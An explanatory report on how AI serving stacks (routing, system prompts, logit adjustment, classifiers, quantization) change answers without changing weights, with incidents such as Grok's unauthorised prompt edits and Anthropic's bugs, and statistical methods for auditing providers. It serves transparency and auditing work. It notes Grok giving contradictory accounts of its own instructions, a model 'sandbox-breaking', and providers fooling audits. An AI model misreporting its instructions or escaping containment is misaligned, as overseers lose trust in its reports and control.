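# Governing the Served AI System Rather Than the Model Weights: Attestation, Confidential Computing and Inference Transparency

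## From model weights to a served answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called model weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference. People who use a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude send their requests to a serving stack, which consists of the model and all the other software and hardware involved in producing the answer.

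Whoever runs that stack can change the answers without changing the weights, for instance by putting hidden instructions before the user's question or by raising the odds of particular words. The operator's rules of this kind, which all sit outside the weights, make up its inference policy. Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that auditing a model differs from auditing the system that answers users, because the same model can behave differently across providers, regions and months. Governing the served system means asking operators to declare their inference policy and, in the more ambitious proposals, to prove with special hardware or cryptography that the declared policy is the one that ran.

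The easiest way to see what such a proof would have to cover is to follow one request. Suppose a user asks an assistant which accounting software to buy, and there are three serious candidates, products A, B and C.

### How a model picks its next word

The request reaches the server as text. Serving software arranges it, with any earlier messages, in a fixed layout for the model, called the chat template. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. In the Python framework that *Flama* (2026) describes, both steps happen before the model receives any input. The list of tokens available to the model at a given moment is its context.

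From the context the model computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. That is a long list: GPT-4's vocabulary runs to more than 100,000 tokens, according to *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (2025), a paper on the design of serving systems. A function by the name of softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(z(w))}{\sum_{v} \exp(z(v))}$$

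Here $z(w)$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the answer so far ends with "I would recommend", each product's name is a single token, and the three names take practically all the probability. If the logits for A, B and C are 2.00, 1.87 and 1.53, their exponentials are about 7.39, 6.49 and 4.62. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25.

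The sampler then chooses a token using these probabilities and its own settings. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low value makes the most likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the three products have probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. At zero, which engineers call greedy decoding, the sampler always chooses A. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p at 0.7, it keeps A and B, so C cannot be chosen. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

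A starting number, called the seed, fully determines the pseudorandom numbers used in the draw. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether providers run models correctly, describes how most modern serving engines use them. For each token in the vocabulary, the engine takes a pseudorandom number from the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. Identical logits and an identical seed therefore give an identical token. The chosen token joins the context, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the loop repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

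Customers who use a model through its programming interface (API) have long been able to set temperature and top-p, but they can no longer do so for some newer models. Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests to Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, fixes top-p at 0.95 for Kimi K2.6 and doesn't let customers change it or the temperature. *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, says that support for such parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Because the sampler shapes every token, these restrictions shift control towards the provider, the firm that runs the serving stack.

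### Before the logits: routing, instructions, retrieval and steering

The request about accounting software may not go to the model the user has in mind. A router chooses which model, and therefore which weights, will answer, without adding any text to the context. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and the user's stated wishes. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead. OpenAI also kept training the router on live signals, such as how often users switched models, so the routing rule could drift while both models stayed the same. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, distinguishes systems that choose a model from the query alone from those that first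 generate a response and then use its quality or confidence to decide whether to try another model.

The system prompt comes next. It consists of instructions that the operator writes and places before the user's message. It changes how the model understands its task and how it behaves, and because its text is in the context, users can sometimes get the model to repeat it. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that those pages do not include. Updates to the app prompts do not carry over to the API, so someone who tests Claude through the API tests it without the instructions that app users get.

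The system may also fetch documents or search results and add them to the context, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. This changes which facts the model can use. If the assistant looks up reviews of A, B and C, the reviews are in the context as tokens and the answer may cite them, but the rule that selected those reviews over others appears in neither the context nor the answer.

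Activation steering changes the long lists of intermediate values, called activations, that a model computes as it processes the context. The operator can add a chosen pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations to strengthen or weaken some trait of the output. This alters the computation that produces the logits without changing the weights or adding text to the context. Most public examples come from research, but the method has appeared in at least one commercial plan. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted a passage, later withdrawn, in which Anthropic listed steering vectors among the means of limiting Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier language models.

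### Adjusting the logits

An operator can also change the model's output scores, or logits, without altering the computation that produces them. This logit adjustment directly changes the probability of chosen tokens, again without adding text to the context. vLLM's *Logits Processors*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source serving engine, documents built-in support for it. The engine handles many requests at once and holds their logits in a table with one row per request and one column per token. Before the table goes to the softmax, a logits processor transforms the rows of requests that have it enabled and leaves the other rows unchanged. Two users can therefore receive different treatment even when the same chip is processing their requests at the same time.

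In the notation that Camargo uses, the operator adds to each logit a score $s(w)$ times a strength $\lambda \geq 0$:

$$z'(w) = z(w) + \lambda s(w)$$

Because the softmax takes exponentials, adding to a logit multiplies the probability:

$$P_{\text{served}}(w) \propto P(w)\,\exp(\lambda s(w))$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be rescaled to add up to one again. The score may depend on the text so far, on what the operator knows about the user, or on an outside objective. Statistical watermarking, which biases word choice in a pattern that a detector can later find, fits the same formula with a pseudorandom rule as $s$.

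In the three-product example, suppose the operator wants to favour B and sets $\lambda s$ to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for B and to zero for A and C. That doubles B's term. The three numbers become 0.40, 0.70 and 0.25, which sum to 1.35, and dividing by 1.35 gives about 0.30 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.19 for C (rounding accounts for the extra hundredth). The model weights have not changed. A loses about a quarter of its probability even though the operator did not adjust its score, and the ratio of A to C stays the same. The effect is larger with greedy decoding, because the assistant switches from always recommending A to always recommending B.

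The push of 0.69 that put B in front was also small. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, offers customers a simple version of the same control, in which they attach a number between −100 and 100 to any token. Values at the extremes should ban or force a token, while values between −1 and 1, such as this one, should only make it less or more likely. A ban also leaves an identifiable gap in what the assistant can write, as Camargo points out, but a push this small leaves every product possible.

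The example is simpler than any real case. Product names often span several tokens, and a recommendation develops over whole paragraphs, so a working policy needs a score that predicts where the text is heading. FUDGE, one of the research methods for this that Camargo reviews, adjusts each token's probability using a prediction of the finished text's properties. Camargo argues only that such steering is feasible, and he says this does not establish that any major provider secretly steers answers for political or commercial ends.

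### Filters and numerical precision

Classifiers, usually smaller models, can inspect the request or the draft answer and block it, replace it or let it through. These filters can change what the user receives, but they add nothing to the model's context. Ordinary formatting software also runs at this stage. For example, the decoder in *Flama* separates a model's reasoning from its answer and its calls to outside tools, so that the rest of the stack can treat each differently.

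Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much a filter can matter. The two products have the same weights, but Fable is for general use and carries extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and some other topics, while Mythos goes to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers catch the requests and the older model answers them. At launch, the apps made this switch automatically and notified the user. In the API, the request failed with a stated reason unless the developer had opted into a fallback. By November 2026, the filter was in effect also a router. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*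 (2026) reported that blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 still went to Opus 4.8, but blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

Numerical precision, the number of bits with which the hardware stores weights and intermediate values, also affects the output. Providers can save memory and money by rounding these values to fewer bits, which is called quantization. Coarser rounding shifts the logits slightly and adds no text to the context. Results vary even at a fixed precision, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. That order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one engine ran the same input 1,000 times through the model Qwen-3-235B with greedy decoding, where chance should play no part, and produced 80 different outputs.

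In their account, a full specification of inference therefore fixes the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampler's settings and the seed. System prompts and retrieved text would count as part of the input. A regulator interested in the served system would need both this specification and the input, plus the router and the filters.

### Who runs which layer

This section distinguishes four roles, since a different firm may fill each one. The developer trains the weights. The provider runs the serving stack. A gateway, such as OpenRouter, forwards customers' requests to providers. The integrator builds the product that the end user sees and often writes its system prompt.

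The coding assistant Cursor involves three of the four roles. In March 2026, Moonshot AI confirmed reports that Cursor's new model, Composer 2, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor accessed through Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor had also trained the model further, so it was both an integrator and partly a developer. Amazon acts as the provider of a model it did not train. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for its cloud customers, states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be at least 0.99.

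Gateways also affect what reaches the model. OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k in requests to Claude Opus 4.7, which no longer supports them. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored one of its own settings for how hard newer Claude models should reason. Since then, it has translated that setting into Anthropic's equivalent. The same customer request could therefore produce a different instruction to the model before and after that date, even if neither the developer nor the customer changed anything. Explaining how an answer was produced may require statements from every firm involved in serving it.

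### Hash, signature and commitment

Most schemes for proving what ran in a serving stack, including those that rely on trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated areas of a chip), use the same three cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a public procedure that always gives the same result for the same file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A quantized copy of a model therefore has a different hash from the original, even if the provider sells both under one name.

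A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key, who uses that key to compute the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign exactly that message, but not whether the message is true.

A commitment binds its author to a file without revealing it. An operator that wants to keep its system prompt private can join the prompt to a long random string and publish the hash of the result. The random string stops outsiders from testing guesses at the wording. If the operator later gives an auditor the prompt and the string, the auditor can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the prompt is the one the operator committed to.

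## Cases in which the serving stack changed what users saw

Since early 2025, a fair number of documented cases have shown an AI product behaving differently because of something other than its model's training. These cases fall into four kinds. In some, a person wrote a bad instruction or added one without permission. In others, the serving software had a fault. In a third group, a firm between the user and the developer delivered a different or degraded model. In the fourth, a provider openly altered answers as a safeguard. When the failure was accidental, users usually noticed it well before anyone could identify the cause, and the full explanation came from the company itself.

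### Unauthorised and ill-judged instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on X, so many people see its mistakes. In February 2025 an employee changed its system prompt so that it ignored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The censorship was brief, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had acted without approval. Users could look into the change unusually directly. In a since-deleted post reproduced in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin said that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do.

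At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone again edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. People who asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, this went on for several hours and users spotted it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with documenting the pattern first. CNBC and Gizmodo then confirmed it. The edit was easy to notice because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, readers could have mistaken the replies for the model's normal output.

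Asking Grok about its instructions did not help, because its answers conflicted. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea, but in other conversations it said it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. xAI gave no firm explanation until two days after the edit, when it published a statement saying that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. The statement did not explain how or name anyone. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

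At around 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a software update brought a set of outdated instructions back into use in xAI's Grok. The next day the bot praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed, and blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews, so a reviewer who read the prompt beforehand might well have approved it.

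By then xAI was already falling short of its promise to publish Grok's prompts. Willison found that the phrase about political correctness appeared nowhere in their GitHub history. xAI was posting the prompts by hand, and he urged it to update the files automatically whenever a new prompt went live. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. The release covered Grok's website, its bot on X and the text xAI inserts ahead of API requests. The institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta offered no transparency about the system prompts of their frontier systems.

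The record since then looks worse. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI's account) listed the last update to the prompt files as 18 November 2025. Several of the company's other projects there had been updated in August and September 2026. The live prompts may not have changed in those ten months, though that would be surprising for a product under active development. Outsiders can't tell from the files, because nothing shows that they match the prompts actually in use.

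A routine one-line change to a system prompt can also make a product worse. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

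### Engineering faults

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail. The most relevant bug here could make the sampler exclude the most likely token, even though the weights had not changed.

Claude's models are too large for a single chip. On Google's TPU chips, the probabilities of different tokens are therefore spread across several chips, and the software has to compare them to find the highest. The model computed these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which turns code into chip instructions, moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates. Anthropic had found this problem in December 2024, when it affected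 requests at temperature zero, and had added a workaround.

In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the highest-probability tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. Whether the bug appeared could also depend on which operations ran before or after the shortcut, or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

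In the three-product example, if the sampler can no longer choose product A, which had a probability of 0.40, then B rises from 0.35 to 0.58 and C from 0.25 to 0.42. A user would struggle to notice because the assistant still recommends a plausible product in a well-formed sentence.

Anthropic confirmed the sampler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. User complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so Anthropic rolled back the change there on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

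A separate misconfiguration, live from 25 August to 2 September, gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, attribute those characters to the dropped-token bug, but Anthropic describes that bug as a separate problem. Attribution is evidently hard even for specialists who have a published explanation.

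The remaining bug was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people got a series of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. The model was also sold under the same name through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where the bug affected at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

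Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks had missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in a public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. The technical explanation followed on 17 September, six weeks after the routing bug began. Until then, outsiders had to rely on contradictory anecdotes. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account of the three bugs suggests otherwise, but customers had no independent way to check.

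A similar problem arose in spring 2026, this time in the product built around the model. On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to save time and money when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

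The 2026 account also describes a deliberate change. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. The company maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim is defensible if "model" means the weights, but less so if it means what people get when they open the program. None of these Claude Code changes affected the API, so an auditor testing the same models there would have missed all of them.

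### Substitution and degradation by intermediaries

When a model's weights are public, outsiders can run it themselves and compare the results with what a vendor serves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is such a model, and many firms sell access to it. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes inconsistent performance across these vendors and no easy way for customers to check. Moonshot therefore built a public benchmark that focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software. It measures whether a vendor's version calls tools on the same occasions as the official version and whether the calls follow the required format. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to the official version on these coarse statistics.

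A low score doesn't prove that the vendor swapped the model. When Moonshot investigated odd results for the later Kimi K2 Thinking, it traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. Another benchmark showed a stark and more puzzling gap between a third-party API and the official one. After testing various providers, Moonshot concluded that such gaps were widespread. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released alongside Kimi K2.6, presents a larger set of tests, including long mathematics problems that reveal quantization damage shorter tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot has an interest in the result because it sells its own API and has used the comparisons to promote it, but it has published most of the tests, so vendors and customers can repeat them. Its accounts give no start or end date for any vendor's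 problem and don't show that any vendor degraded the model on purpose.

Buyers of closed models are in a weaker position, especially if they use unofficial resellers. These resellers, known as relays or shadow APIs, charge less or sell in countries where the developer does not. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Some of that research may report results for a model that its authors never used. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 services.

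Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three services. They used fingerprinting, which sends chosen questions to a model and finds the known model with the most similar replies. In 11 of 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. GPT-5 from two of the services looked most like GLM-4, a much cheaper open model, and GPT-4o-mini from another looked like the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In a trial on servers running known models, fingerprinting wrongly flagged a server that was running the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

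Not all 11 failures are evidence of cheating. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model of the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a seller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that substitution. Zhang and colleagues describe claims as deceptive when the label and the fingerprint disagree, but they say that a mismatch does not establish intent.

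In the audit's oddest result, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84% through Google's own API to about 37% through each of the three services. Yet the fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Either the fingerprinting failed or something else in the serving stack lowered the correct model's accuracy. The audit covers a limited period, so it cannot show when any of these problems began or whether a service changed models over time.

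In a later audit with newer models, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays and compared their answers to factual questions with those from the official services. They flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would still turn up about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best. In a second test 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six of the relays again, but seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag, so a single test could easily mislead a customer.

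Wu and colleagues found evidence in the bills that doesn't depend on the answers. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did, and account balances showed that at least one relay charged for the surplus. Hidden instructions placed before the customer's message or false accounting could explain the extra tokens. Four relays also returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, although none did so in the second round.

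Wu and colleagues do not say which models the relays were running, and they do not accuse anyone of malice. Such caution is generally justified because, as Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, a substituted model can look the same from outside as added retrieval, tools or another change in the serving stack.

### Declared safeguards

Some providers change answers on purpose and say so, as Google does with its statistical watermark, SynthID-Text. The basic idea is easiest to see in an older scheme that Camargo describes, in which a pseudorandom rule divides the vocabulary into preferred and non-preferred tokens and the sampler favours the preferred ones. The pattern can't be detected in one sentence, but over a long passage the preferred tokens appear too often for chance. SynthID-Text can stay in place indefinitely, and a reader is unlikely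 to notice it. Outsiders know about it because its developers described it in *Nature* in 2024. Camargo treats it as a precedent for systematically altering token selection in a production system while preserving the general quality of the text.

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the apps told users each time its safeguards switched them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users could therefore attribute a disappointing answer to the router immediately, which customers in the 2025 routing failure could not do. But users see notices only for the switches that the provider chooses to announce. The steering vectors in Anthropic's withdrawn passage about Fable 5 would have left the same model answering, so users would have seen no change unless the company added a notice.

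### Covert steering

No one has shown that a major provider secretly adjusts logits for commercial or political ends. Camargo claims only that this is feasible, and offers hypothetical scenarios with illustrative figures, including a state that imposes its preferred framing and an assistant that favors a sponsor's product without labeling it as sponsored.

After xAI removed the February edit, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump as sources of misinformation stayed softer than before. The Decoder reports that this was still so in tests in April 2025, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, and suggests that the company may have been adjusting output probabilities or retraining the model. When someone called for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The tests are evidence that Grok's behaviour had changed, but further training, different search results or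 adjusted logits could each have produced those answers, and xAI's published prompts would not reveal any of them.

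## What tests from outside can detect and what they cannot attribute

The April 2025 tests of Grok showed that its answers had changed, but not why, and anyone who tests an AI service from outside faces the same difficulty. Detection means showing that the service behaves differently from some reference (such as a trusted copy of the model or the same service a month earlier), while attribution means identifying which part of the serving stack causes the difference. Camargo treats these as separate problems because an auditor can have overwhelming evidence of a difference and still not know where it comes from.

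Most of the research uses black-box tests, in which the auditor sends prompts and sees only the replies. These tests can now detect some differences cheaply, at least when the model's weights are public and the provider is not trying to fool the auditor. They are much worse at identifying the cause of a difference, and part of this weakness is mathematical, so more queries will not remove it.

### Comparing completions with a reference

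A model usually answers the same prompt differently each time, so a single mismatch means little. Outputs can differ even with greedy decoding, which removes chance from the sampler. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several providers using greedy decoding, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. An auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers.

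Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test. The auditor picks about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten completions of each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service. In their main experiments, each prompt was a fragment of a Wikipedia article that the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. The auditor then takes pairs of completions of the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count $k$. If $P$ is the reference and $Q$ the service, the test statistic is

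$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over pairs. The first term measures how alike two completions from the reference are, the second does the same for the service, and the last compares one from each. If both sources have the same distribution, mixed pairs are as alike as unmixed ones and $D$ is zero, apart from sampling noise.

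In the accounting-software example, the unadjusted model recommended products A, B and C with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the adjustment in favour of B changed these to about 0.30, 0.52 and 0.19. If each answer is just a product name, two answers from the unadjusted model agree 34.5% of the time, two from the adjusted model agree 39.1% of the time, and one from each agree 34.6% of the time, so $D$ is about 0.04. To judge whether such a value could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the two batches, shuffle them into new pairs of batches many times, and see how often a shuffle produces a $D$ at least as large.

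A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten completions per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against a mix of quantized and watermarked models. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. Swaps between unrelated models were easy to detect, but swaps within the Llama family went undetected about a quarter of the time when the auditor could compare only characters, not tokens.

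They then tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a particular model at a particular provider) that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was from Llama 3 8B. But the sampled texts kept citing the same publisher and the same year, which suggests that Perplexity was serving the right model with a less random sampler. A large distance from the reference is therefore poor evidence of a large change in the weights.

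### Ranking ordinary answers

Asking for ten continuations of the same odd fragment also makes an audit easy to spot, and a provider that recognises an audit can defeat it by serving the advertised model to the auditor and something else to everyone else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the service only once. The trusted copy on the auditor's own machine answers each prompt 100 times.

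The auditor scores each answer by finding each token's position in the trusted model's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those positions. For each prompt, the auditor then ranks the service's answer by score among the 100 reference answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model in the same way, these ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor checks whether they do with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test.

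In the three-product case, A is the model's most likely answer, so it takes up the bottom 40% of the scale, with B taking the next 35% and C the top 25%. The service that favours B puts only about 30% of its answers in the bottom range and 52% in the middle. Over many prompts, that excess in the middle becomes hard to explain as chance.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per audit and assumed that the provider might send only some requests to the substitute. They report the detection rate averaged over every share of traffic from 0% to 100%. For models rounded to 4 bits, their test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, and in each case did better than the two-sample test with the same number of API calls. For 8-bit versions, it averaged between 0.05 and 0.13, not far above the 5% false-alarm rate. The two-sample test did slightly better on two of the three 8-bit models, but its highest average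 was 0.16. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were far easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. Their test also detected changes to temperature and top-p.

That breadth helps the tests detect a change but doesn't help identify its cause, since a hidden instruction, rounded weights and a different temperature all produce the same verdict. A trivial software difference can produce it too. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B through Hugging Face's service, the two-sample test flagged it every time, while the rank test rarely did. The service was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the two-sample test's detection rate fell to 21%.

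### Partial substitution and honest variation

A provider that diverts only some of its traffic is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from the originals. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the two-sample test's power fell to about 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest service. On smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the substitute. The 77.4% median also covers coarser 4-bit rounding and watermarks, which partly explains why it is higher.

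Other approaches did even worse. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version of a model, but the classifiers were right only about half the time when distinguishing originals from 8-bit versions, no better than chance. Benchmark scores also barely differed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Asking a model what it is reveals at best its family, and a one-line system prompt can make it name a different family.

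Honest providers choose different temperatures, cut-offs and penalties for repeated words, mostly without documenting them, so a test tuned to one reference set-up may wrongly flag a provider that serves the right model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated both older tests in *API-TAIL* to tolerate a range of such settings. On short replies, with 200 requests and a tenth of the traffic diverted, neither test detected the diversion. A separate check with ten replies per prompt, closer to the two-sample test's original design, also gave a power of zero.

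One auditing method assumes that an honest setting makes all of a provider's answers somewhat more or less predictable, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, compared with what that model would normally produce, then fits a single temperature to remove the shift common to the whole batch. The auditor counts the answers that still exceed the expected surprise by more than three standard deviations, and flags the service if the count is above the highest threshold needed for any of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations.

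On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of the traffic diverted to a substitute model, the method caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. In one combination, it caught at most 7% of cases, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic diverted. The substitute in that combination was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings and long answers.

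How far a flag can be trusted depends partly on which configurations the test treats as acceptable. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the acceptable configurations, the false-alarm rate for the developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short replies. One provider that openly documents adding its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the customer was promised. Statistics cannot settle which changes are legitimate, so someone has to decide that before a test can detect illegitimate ones.

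All these methods also need a trusted reference. An auditor can make one if the model's weights are open. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, an outsider can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one, but has no independent copy to check the developer's service against.

### Watching one service over time

An auditor without a reference copy of the model can compare a service with its own past. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them). These values carry far more information than the token alone. Because they fluctuate between requests, the auditor averages them over ten requests and compares the averages from two dates. In controlled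 trials, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

Members of the same team later found a substitute that works with text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied for first place. If tokens A and B had equal logits, greedy decoding would sometimes return A and sometimes B because of tiny rounding differences. If B's logit then rose slightly, only B would appear. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, sampling five such prompts three times each per day, and found eight lasting changes.

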